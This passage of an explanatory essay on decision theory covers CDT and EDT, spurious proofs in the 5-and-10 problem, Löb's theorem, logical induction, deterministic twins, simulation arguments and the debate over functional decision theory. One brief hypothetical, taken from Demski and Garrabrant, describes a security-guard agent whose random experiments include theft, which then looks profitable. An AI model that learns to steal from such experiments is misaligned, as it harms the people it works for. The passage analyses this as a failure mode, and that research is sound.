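McNamara keeps CDT's formula and lets the context determine what to hold fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent holds its contents fixed and takes both boxes. When an agent bets on L, the question is whether L is true, so she holds its truth or falsity fixed and affirms it. Two questions are relevant to Suzie's bet, one about the distant past and one about the laws, and holding the answer to each fixed favours a different bet. McNamara adds a method for handling this kind of indeterminacy and argues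 that the resulting theory recommends the winning bet.

His approach fits ordinary speech, in which people hold different things fixed in different conversations. But it needs a way to identify the relevant questions without already knowing which bet is right. Elga mentions this difficulty too, especially for choices that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

Others would change the account of counterfactuals. McNamara lists Dmitri Gallow among those who favour a new semantics for them, and Elga mentions proposals that use impossible worlds. Elga warns that these proposals give up fairly basic assumptions, so their appeal depends on whether anyone can work out an alternative foundation.

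### What evidential decision theory gains

Unmodified EDT recommends Bet 2, because the probability of P is 0 given that Suzie takes Bet 1 and 1 given that she takes Bet 2. It also recommends affirming L, as long as affirming L is not evidence against L. An agent who follows EDT considers only histories that, as far as she knows, may be the actual one, so she never has to imagine a miracle or a different past to evaluate an action she won't take.

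But these bets do not establish EDT, since Kment's theory and the selective theory also recommend Bet 2. EDT's defenders still have to explain why people should seek good news about things they can't bring about. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for coffee and a heart disease, but coffee itself doesn't affect the heart. If a woman gave up coffee, that might be good news about her genes, but it wouldn't protect her. Eells and Jeffrey would say that once she has noticed her liking for coffee, drinking it tells her nothing more about the gene. That defence does not undermine the case for Bet 2, because the link between Suzie's bet and P follows from determinism and the content of P, so self-examination couldn't remove it.

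EDT can also produce an undefined value. If Suzie became certain that she would not take Bet 1, evaluating that bet would mean dividing by zero. She avoids this as long as she is uncertain about what she will do, but staying uncertain may be harder for a program that can prove things about its own code.

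## Programs that reason about their own source code

When Suzie considers the bet she will not take, she has to imagine a small breach of the laws of nature or a slightly different past. A deterministic program that reasons about its own source code has a harder problem, because any output it does not give is logically impossible. The output of a piece of code for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. A different past or different laws might make the computer break down, but they would not change the correct result of running the code.

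Philosophers call a counterfactual about something impossible a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox theory, every counterpossible is true, so it is true that whales would behave differently if they were fish, and also true that they would behave just as they do now. This doesn't help a program compare its outputs. It would be true that an output it will not give would earn it a million dollars, and also true that the same output would earn it nothing.

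Ordinary logic has the same feature, because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how this can cause errors in a method that evaluates a program's options by searching for proofs. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low". High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The method looks first for an option that provably yields 3. Since the program provably does not output Med, one can prove that it gets 3 if it outputs Med. If the method checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

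One could reply that a program that always outputs "Low" has no options to evaluate. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. By McCarthy's criterion, neither the rock nor this program chooses, because neither compares anything. But the same problem can affect programs that do compare their options.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use to introduce the difficulty. A program, A, can output 5 or 10 and receives that many dollars. It knows the payment rule and its own code, which is roughly this:

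```
search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form
    "if A outputs 5, it gets x dollars,
     and if A outputs 10, it gets y dollars"
    where x is greater than y
if the search finds one, output 5
otherwise, output 10
```

If the search is long enough, A always takes $5, even though it takes the smaller sum only if it finds a proof that doing so pays better.

The sentence that misleads it, M, is "if A outputs 5, it gets $5, and if A outputs 10, it gets $0". Suppose the search finds a proof of M:

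1. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
2. A then gets $5, so the first half of M is true.
3. A does not output 10. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the second half of M is true as well.
4. So M is true.

The proof makes A take $5, which makes the proved sentence true. A makes no logical error, but its design mistakenly uses the "if" of logic where a decision needs a counterfactual. In logic, "if A outputs 10, it gets nothing" is true here only because A doesn't output 10.

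So far this shows only that M would be true *if* A found a proof of it, not that such a proof exists.

### How Löb's theorem supplies the proof

The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can prove facts about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

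The four steps above use only A's code and the payment rule, so they can also be carried out in the formal system. The system can therefore prove "if M is provable, then M is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove M, and a long enough search will find the proof.

Löb's theorem implies that if a system could prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, it could prove every P, including 0 = 1. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems too obvious to have any consequences. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that applying the theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

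Löb's own proof relies on a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then M is true". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then M is true", and can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove M. We already know that if M is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, M is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and M follows.

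Löb's theorem can also work in a program's favour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's, because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers have formalised such arguments in the proof-checking language Lean 4 and can generate the cooperation proofs automatically for pairs of programs.

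### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since A looks only for a reason to take $5. If it looked for a reason to take $10 and otherwise took $5, then by the same argument it would take $10. A fairer program would accept the first proof that assigned a value to each output, and take whichever output had the higher value. If it tried short proofs first, it would take $10, because the payment rule is so simple that the proof giving each output its actual value is very short.

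That advantage disappears if the payment rule is more complicated. Suppose the rule still pays A $10 for outputting 10, but only after a long calculation. An honest proof has to include the whole calculation, whereas a misleading proof can skip it, since it assumes that A never outputs 10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an online post, makes this point about a program that gets its proofs from a separate proof-finder. The finder can lead the program to the worse action even though every proof is valid. The post adds that if the long calculation resulted in no payment, the program might make the right choice because of a misleading proof.

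Another post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, suggests that the argument may conflate "M is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of M". These are different claims, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the steps of the derivation where the difference matters. The program must know enough about the order of its own search to be sure that a misleading proof about the $10, if there is one, will turn up before one that isn't misleading. So the objection narrows the problem without removing it, because a program's knowledge of its own code can still cause the failure when combined with knowledge of its search order, though not by itself.

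### Acting against any proof about oneself

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, set out in full. Before it compares anything, the program checks whether its formal system proves that it will *not* take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. The whole procedure has three steps:

1. If the system proves that A does not take action a, take a.
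2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a value u such that the system proves "if A takes a, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest value.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". It resembles Bob's defiance of forecasts, but the program would contradict only proofs in its own formal system, and if that system proves only truths, there are none to contradict. If the system proved that A does not output 10, A would output 10, and the system would have proved something false. The system also cannot prove that A *will* output 10, since that would imply that A does not output 5, which the same argument rules out.

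The rule also prevents the system from proving the misleading sentence that if A outputs 10, it gets $0. The system can prove from the payment rule alone that if A outputs 10, it gets $10. Together, these two sentences would imply that A does not output 10, which the system cannot prove. The only values A can find are therefore $5 for outputting 5 and $10 for outputting 10, so it outputs 10.

A is still deterministic, and anyone who assumes that its formal system proves only truths can follow the argument above and conclude in advance that A takes $10. The system itself cannot reach this conclusion because, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true.

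Benson-Tilsen considers a simple class of programs that know their search order. Each program looks for proofs about one possible payoff at a time and accepts the first it finds for each action. He shows that starting with the best conceivable payoff is the only strategy that guarantees the best action. If the proof system then proved that A does not take some action, it would also prove that the action earns the best payoff, and A would take it. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. It also explains why the method that recommended Med to a constant program works when a program applies it to itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a program cannot be misled into an action it provably does not take, because the proof would lead it to take that action.

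### What the rule costs

Slepnev's version needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a sentence has a proof of any length. No computer can do this, for the reasons Turing gave about the halting problem, so a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it considers.

Suppose that the honest proofs have at most 1,000 symbols. A misleading proof of the same length, combined with an honest one, would give a proof of slightly more than 2,000 symbols that A does not output 10. To rule out the misleading proof, A must therefore check every possible proof up to that length before it compares its options. Doubling the length squares the number of strings to check, so brute force is impractical even for a small problem. The programmer must also know how long the honest proofs are. Slepnev disliked an earlier version with a length limit because nobody could derive the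 limit from the description of the problem alone.

The protection also covers only the proofs that the program checks. A complete record of the program's run proves what it outputs, and the program misses this proof only because the record is longer than any proof it examines.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that the program seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule or delete it.

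The rule can also distort the comparison it is supposed to protect. Suppose A can take either $10 or a box. The box contains $20 unless A's formal system can prove that A does not take the box, in which case it is empty. The system has no such proof, so the box contains $20. But the system can prove, again by Löb's theorem, that A takes the box only if the rule forces it to. The rule forces A to take the box only if the system has proved that A does not take it, and in that case the box is empty. A therefore values the box at nothing and takes the $10.

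Some programs avoid misleading proofs without an explicit rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a program that spends a fixed time searching for proofs that an action earns *at least* some amount, then takes the action with the highest proved minimum. A misleading proof that outputting 10 earns at least $0 does no harm once the program has also proved that outputting 10 earns at least $10. The program also cannot find a proof that outputting 5 earns at least $1,000, because it would then output 5, get $5 and make the proved sentence false. This approach is simpler than playing chicken, but the time limit must still be long enough to find the proof that outputting 10 earns at least $10.

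### How this compares with human deliberation

The rule against proving one's own output resembles the philosophers' claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. Under both, other people may know what the agent will do, but the agent must not know it yet. Both also allow the agent conditional knowledge, such as "if I output 10, I get $10". The reason for the rule recalls Levi's worry about vacuous principles of choice. A program that has proved it won't output 10 can prove any conditional that begins "if I output 10", because all such conditionals are vacuously true, so it can't use them to compare its options.

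But the program's rule supports only the weak thesis, which forbids certainty about one's options. A proof gives certainty, but a program that obeys the rule can still estimate that it is 70% likely to output 10. The strong thesis would forbid even that estimate.

Certainty also causes different failures in the two settings. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an action with probability zero is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by that probability. The proof-searching program can prove that an action it has ruled out earns any amount at all. The philosophers' thesis is also supposed to hold for anyone who deliberates rationally, whereas a programmer can leave out Nesov's rule and the program will still compare its options, though it may do so badly.

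### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

A program could instead treat its own output as uncertain. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one. A program that knew its own code and obeyed the theory perfectly would already be certain of its output. But a mathematician who has not finished a calculation can reasonably be only partly confident of the answer, even though it follows from what she knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues therefore look for a different standard for uncertainty about logical facts in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

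*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm is like a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The main requirement is roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

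About one digit of pi in ten is a 7, so if the market kept pricing "this digit is 7" at 50 cents for digits nobody had calculated, a trader could get rich by selling the shares every time. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only when someone proved a sentence would measure provability instead of truth. The actual method also values shares according to which combinations of sentences could be true together, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one even if neither is provable.

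With probabilities like these, a program can represent uncertainty about its own output while still computing it. A discussion of the post *On decision-prediction fixed points* addresses whether counterfactual reasoning needs such uncertainty. One reader observes that he can know exactly what a noughts-and-crosses program will do and still ask what would happen if it moved elsewhere. The reply is that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of the code would find that supposing a different move leads to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The reader can ask his question because he treats the move as separate from the code that produces it.

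### Why uncertainty is not enough

A program that gives each of its outputs some probability avoids dividing by zero, but its estimates can still be absurd. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose A outputs 5 unless this happens, and the damage costs $100 to repair. Given that A outputs 10, it has almost certainly been hit, so the expected value of outputting 10 is about $10 − $100 = −$90. A therefore outputs 5, which keeps the estimate accurate. The conditional probability correctly reflects what could cause A to output 10, but it doesn't measure what A would gain by doing so.

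Demski and Garrabrant consider having the program occasionally try each action at random. If A sometimes outputs 10 while its circuits are working, it will learn that this pays $10. This works only if A cannot predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise, it could treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to ensure this unpredictability is to have A take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is a probabilistic version of playing chicken.

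An agent that tries actions at random to learn their consequences can still draw the wrong conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the agent's source code. The interviewer might not predict a theft that occurs only as a rare random experiment, and the theft might go unpunished, so stealing looks profitable. If the agent then adopted stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

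### Whether logical counterfactuals now have an account

A satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals would explain what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not actually give. Soares and Fallenstein had no such account in 2015. They asked which laws of logic would fail if the algorithm's output were different and how that failure would affect other algorithms, but they were not sure these questions were meaningful. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, needs such an account to compare the possible outputs of a decision procedure.

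Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a better theory of logical uncertainty would help. *Logical Induction* made progress on logical uncertainty the following year, but Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem in 2019. They observed that people have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take it may have a silly idea of what would have to be true for her to take the $5 ("I'd have to be blind!"), but she still sees that $5 is less. Demski and Garrabrant infer that people are doing something nobody yet knows how to write down.

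More recent work makes parts of the problem precise. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove the common claim that AIXI fails when it is part of that world. They concentrate on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate an action that has zero probability under the agent's current policy. The agent infers that if it takes the action, it must be in a different universe from the actual one, and it uses that universe to estimate the result. This gives the action a value, but it doesn't answer Soares and Fallenstein's question, which was what would follow if *this* algorithm, in *this* world, gave another output. That question still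 seems to have no generally accepted answer.

In a discussion of the post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a reader suggests a simple repair for the 5-and-10 problem, which is to have the program set aside its own source code while it evaluates an output. The program assumes "A outputs 10" in place of the code, works out the payment, does the same for 5, and chooses the output that pays more. No contradiction arises, because the assumptions no longer include the code that rules out that output. McCarthy and Hayes did much the same when they cut an automaton's output lines and fed in signals from outside.

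The repair restores the separation between agent and world that Demski and Garrabrant wanted to do without. This is harmless if the program appears only once in its world, at a place the programmer has marked. But if a predictor has its own copy of the code, perhaps rewritten in another language, replacing the code in one place leaves that copy unchanged. The program would then compare its outputs as if the prediction would be the same for all of them.

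## Copies and simulations that decide alike

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs will act alike, even if no signal passes between them. Some people conclude that an agent in this position has no choice to make, while others think its choice settles what both copies do.

### Whether prediction removes the choice

According to one argument against choice, you are not free in an action if somebody can predict it better than chance, however hard you try to stop them. This argument does not depend on determinism. On this view, asking what you should do in Newcomb's problem is as confused as asking what a finished circuit should output.

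A correct forecast doesn't by itself show that you acted unfreely. If a friend predicts that you will get up tomorrow and you do, you may have done so freely, because you weren't trying to prove her wrong. But suppose she bets you $100,000 that she can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out on, and be right on more than 75% of mornings for a month. You now have a strong reason to be unpredictable. If she wins anyway, the argument goes, you were not choosing the side freely.

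The same reasoning applies to a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which an algorithm has observed people for years and sorted them very accurately into groups of cooperators and groups of defectors. The members of each group then cooperate or defect without talking to each other. If everyone cooperates, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the others get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

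| | Everyone else in your group cooperates | Everyone else in your group defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $100 | $0 |
| You defect | $200 | $0 |

Defecting is never worse for you, yet the cooperators get $100 each and the defectors get nothing. According to the argument, this seems puzzling only because the story assumes that nobody can fool the algorithm. A free person could behave like a cooperator for years and defect at the last minute. So anyone who is free should defect, and should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while anyone who isn't free has nothing to decide. People who can bind themselves in advance should do so.

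The bet about the bed tests randomness rather than choice. The friend must be right on at least 23 of thirty mornings. If she were guessing, she would manage that only about once in 380 attempts, so her success would be good evidence that you cannot produce a random sequence. But if you get out on the left because your slippers are there, you have still picked a side for a reason, whether or not you could have hidden the pattern.

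The argument's condition, that the agent is trying to defeat the predictor, also need not hold in Newcomb's problem. A woman who takes one box because she wants the million has no such aim, so the forecast about her is like the forecast that you will get up. The claim that an unfree agent has nothing to decide repeats the idle argument, but a predetermined action can still depend on how the agent deliberates.

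Defenders of choice under prediction imagine a person copied into a data centre, where she runs as a deterministic program. She considers a job offer, weighs the salary against the longer journey and accepts. Anyone with another copy could have learned her answer first, but she still had to work it out, by the same steps as before. If those steps amounted to choosing when her brain carried them out, it is hard to see why moving them to a computer would change that. A forecast she never sees does not close any option that was open to her before. An opponent can insist that a real chooser could do something else until the last moment, but that is the old dispute about what "could" means.

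### The comparison with calculators

Both sides compare the agent to a calculator. When someone enters 71 + 12, the calculator shows 83, and nobody would discuss whether it should have shown 84. Those who deny that deterministic agents choose say the same is true of any agent that runs as an algorithm. Those who think such agents do choose point out that calculators everywhere show 83 without communicating, because the sum determines the answer on every machine. They say an agent's decision procedure likewise determines both what the agent does and what an accurate predictor expects.

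The comparison with calculators explains how distant machines can agree, but it is a poor model of choosing. A calculator does not consider showing 84, work out what would follow and reject that option. By McCarthy's criterion, neither a calculator nor a thermostat chooses, so the example does not show that agents who do compare options lack a choice.

Two copies of McCarthy's greedy John would make a better comparison. If somebody reverses the payoffs for both, both will switch because each compared the amounts. An agent can therefore agree with a distant copy and still be choosing. It remains unclear whether one copy should count the other's action as a result of its own.

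### Deterministic twins

Whether deterministic agents choose matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma between perfect copies. In one example, a deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. Experimenters copy it exactly, move the copy far away and show both systems the same simulated room. Each system can either send a million dollars to the other or take a thousand dollars for itself.

| | Your twin sends | Your twin takes |
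|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking the thousand, because taking it leaves you $1,000 richer whatever your twin does. If you are 99% confident that your twin will take, the causal values are $10,000 for sending and $11,000 for taking, as in Newcomb's problem. But you know that you will get a million if you send and a thousand if you take, so you shouldn't expect either amount.

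Defenders of sending say that each twin in effect controls the other. If you want certain words to appear on the distant whiteboard, you can write them on yours. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, because your twin would do whatever you did. Tossing a coin would help only if the coin were outside the simulation, since the two simulated coins would land the same way.

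Some defenders extend this control to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program, already had a definite result, and on Friday you settle what that result was. You don't change it from one thing into another, but nobody in a deterministic world changes the future in that way either, and people still decide what to do.

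Critics answer that "control" is a misleading word for correlation. Two atoms with the same starting position and velocity, in identical surroundings, also move alike, though neither controls the other. The twins match because of the earlier copying. If you controlled your twin's hand, your twin would equally control yours.

The effects of interfering with one twin support the critics. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in your computer at the last moment and makes you send the money, your twin will still take the thousand. But if someone had changed the program before copying it, or changed the amounts in both rooms, both twins might have acted differently. So the shared program and inputs control what both twins do, and neither computer controls the other.

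This does not justify the causal calculation. When you deliberate, you carry out the program's comparison, and the same comparison has the same result in the other room. You could send while your twin takes only if something malfunctioned. You have reason to leave that outcome out, much as Suzie has reason to leave out the $10 she could win only if something broke the laws of nature. You can accept this without believing that you control your twin at a distance.

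The case for sending weakens as the twins become less alike. If one has a red hat and the other a blue one, they will probably still agree. If only one of them sees a light that signals the other has already chosen, that twin may start to reason differently.

David Lewis rejected this kind of argument. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he argued that the two problems are the same, because the other prisoner's decision can serve as a prediction of one's own. He would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, and however certain they were of deciding alike, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. If he is right that the problems are the same, someone who sends the million to her twin should also take one box when the predictor uses a sufficiently good replica of her.

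### Whether a run made for prediction chooses

Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To predict whether he will take the thousand, someone could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper.

Whether a replica chooses depends on what happens inside it, not on why somebody made it. If it works out the results of taking one box and of taking both, and compares them to decide which to do, it meets McCarthy's criterion as fully as the original does. Its selection also determines whether the predictor fills the box. The replica has still chosen even if the predictor switches it off straight afterwards, just as a woman who signs her will and dies a minute later has still chosen her heirs.

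Many forecasts involve no such comparison. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another predictor might paint the transparent box green, knowing that you will struggle to leave your favourite colour behind. The first predictor can forecast your choice from the choices other people have made, without weighing a million dollars against a thousand, and you choose only after the forecast.

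Some prediction methods are harder to classify. A predictor might use a rough mental model that includes only some of the considerations the agent weighs. She might also prove what a program will output without retracing its steps. Predictions made this way could be right every time without the proof containing anything that chooses.

One reader of MacAskill's essay suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might itself be conscious. That would complicate the ethics of prediction, but whether the model chooses would still depend on whether it compares options.

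### An agent that may be the simulation

If the predictor runs a full simulation, a woman looking at the boxes may be unable to tell whether she is the simulated run or the real one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, uses this uncertainty to argue for taking one box. Suppose she gives each role a probability of one half and, in either role, cares only about how much money the real run gets.

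| Her role | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The real run finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box instead of nothing |
| Real run | The real run gets $1,000 less |

The expected gain from taking one box is therefore:

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

This is ordinary causal reasoning, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. The $499,500 also doesn't depend on what she expects the other run to do.

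The argument works only if the woman cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If the simulated room had a sign reading "simulation", the simulated woman could take one box and the real one could take both, and the forecast would be wrong. The assumption that she has a probability of one half of being the simulation matters much less. If that probability is q, taking one box is better whenever q × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × 1,000, so q only has to exceed 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

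The most disputable assumption is that the simulated woman cares about the real one's money. Aaronson made this explicit when a reader asked what the simulated person would find in the box, replying that it doesn't matter and that she might vanish after deciding. But suppose each woman cares only about the money she gets herself, and the simulation ends before the simulated one gets any. Taking one box then gains her nothing if she is simulated and loses her $1,000 if she is real, an expected loss of $500, so a selfish woman should take both.

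Aaronson noticed that a puzzle by Adam Elga invites the opposite assumption. In Aaronson's version, Dr. Evil is on a moon base and may be either the original or a perfect clone. If the original presses a button, the attack will kill the clone. The proposed solution is that he shouldn't press it because he may be the clone, but this reason matters to him only if the clone cares about its own survival. Aaronson concluded that he could accept both this solution and his own solution to Newcomb's problem only if he found an essential difference between the cases. He suggested that Newcomb's problem specifies only the real person's interests, so it makes sense to go by those. That may be a fair reading of Newcomb's problem, but it gives a selfish simulated person no motive to help the real one.

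A reader also objected that Dr. Evil does no harm by pressing the button if he is the clone, and has no reason to care about the clone if he is the original. Aaronson replied that perfect clones must make the same choice. This is the argument about deterministic twins, which goes beyond Dr. Evil's uncertainty about whether he is the clone or the original.

That uncertainty does not help CDT with the twins. Both are real and each wants money for herself, so a causal reasoner will take the thousand whichever twin she might be. The uncertainty also doesn't help when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, because there is then no simulation that she could be.

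### Treating every run as one decision

Under timeless decision theory, an agent can decide without knowing which run of its computation it is. According to Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent should choose as if it controlled the result of its computation wherever that computation runs, including in simulations.

Yudkowsky gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact starting state of each but haven't done the multiplication. According to a standard causal diagram, learning what one display shows should then not change what you expect the other to show. But if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

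An agent can represent its own decision in the same way. To evaluate an action, it sets the node for its own computation to that action and follows the arrows to its body, its copies and any simulation of it. The diagram correctly represents what one can infer about the displays. But setting the node means supposing that a computation gives a result it does not give, and there is still no accepted account of such logical counterfactuals.

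Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, also argues that a predictor differs from a mere common cause. In his example, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum is slightly protective. It reduces the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among the rest. Chewing is therefore evidence of having the gene, but it is still the better choice. Before the predictor examined her, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box, since that would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum. This is a real difference, although a causal theorist can reply that binding oneself beforehand is a different act from taking one box afterwards.

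Functional decision theory (FDT) develops the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively" depends on that function. They distinguish this from statistical correlation. The gum gene does not compute anyone's decision, so an agent who follows FDT chews gum. She takes one box because the predictor's model represents her decision procedure, and she cooperates with her twin for the same reason. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) presents the theory and adds a new case in which Levinstein and Soares think the best action is one that CDT rules out as worse in every state.

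### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which the agent can see what her choice will do. She is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A note explains that a long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases.

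CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends the left box, because if the agent's algorithm had output "left", the simulation would have done the same, and there would be no bomb. He holds that an agent who is certain what each action will lead to should take the one with the better result, and that any plausible decision theory must respect this.

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, defended FDT in the comments, arguing that we should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction. Someone disposed to take the left box saves $100 almost every time and burns once in 10²⁴ cases. That is the better gamble unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning. Demski compares an agent who objects once she has seen the bomb to a gambler who calls an excellent bet irrational because he lost it. This is a good argument for having the disposition, but the agent,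 unlike the gambler, can still avoid the loss by paying $100.

Another reader pointed out that we aren't told what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would obviously have taken the left box. An agent who sees a bomb then knows that she is real and that the predictor made a mistake, so she can take the right box and still follow the spirit of FDT. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is disposed to take the left box, she is almost certainly the simulation, since the real agent would see a bomb only after a very rare mistake. Taking the left box would then save the real agent $100. But an agent who cares only about herself should still pay for the right box, because doing so saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. As in Aaronson's argument, much depends on whether the agent in one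 run cares about the agent in the other.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to make FDT's advice more acceptable by treating it as advice about keeping commitments. Everyone agrees that one would benefit from committing in advance to refuse a blackmailer who can predict one's response. The essay therefore proposes a general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, even when doing so is no longer rational. MacAskill had similarly suggested using CDT to judge actions and characters separately, so that defecting can be the right action even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

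This explains why someone might take the left box, but only by giving up the claim that doing so is rational. It also leaves out part of why the twins example is persuasive. The twins' reason for sending the million does not depend on an earlier resolution, and it is just as good if they first think of it after the copying.

### What counts as the same decision

An agent that treats every run of its algorithm as one decision has to know what counts as a run. A predictor who bases her forecast on nationality is not running anybody's algorithm, so MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, recommends taking both boxes against her. Demski is willing to accept this in some cases. The recommendation fits the difference between simulations and statistics, since a predictor who looks only at your passport would have made the same forecast however you reasoned. But people who take one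 box may end up richer against this predictor too, so FDT's defenders can't rely only on the fact that one-boxers end up richer.

MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a statistical link from a prediction. Suppose a physical trait inclines people to take one box and also mechanically causes the million to be put in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a clerk checks for the trait and puts in the money. If the clerk counts as a predictor, the recommendation changes to taking one box. If the clerk were made more sophisticated in tiny steps, the recommendation would have to change at one of them.

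Demski replies that every decision theory has such thresholds, because a tiny change in value can make one option better than another. But near an ordinary threshold the two options are almost equally good, whereas here the calculated value of an option could jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid the jump if dependence came in degrees. They say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure it.

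MacAskill doubts there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. This calculator gives the negative of every answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but if the sign means the opposite in that country, the two machines do the same arithmetic in different notation.

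This example is less damaging than it looks, because someone who sees 7,336 on our calculator can expect −7,336 on the foreign one whichever interpretation we choose. MacAskill's wider worry is harder to answer. Under a loose enough interpretation, some process in the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm, so she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she considered a different action. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must not have this consequence, and considers the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

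### Whether agents who follow FDT do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks the answer depends on how one measures success. Once a blackmailer has made his threat, someone who pays $1 to avoid ruin does far better than someone who refuses. People known to refuse may receive fewer threats, but someone who has already been threatened can no longer avoid the threat.

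Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But an engineer could get much the same benefit by giving followers of CDT different desires. If each twin cared about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, causal reasoning would lead both to stay silent. Changing the agents' desires is sensible advice for an engineer, but it doesn't settle what selfish twins should do.

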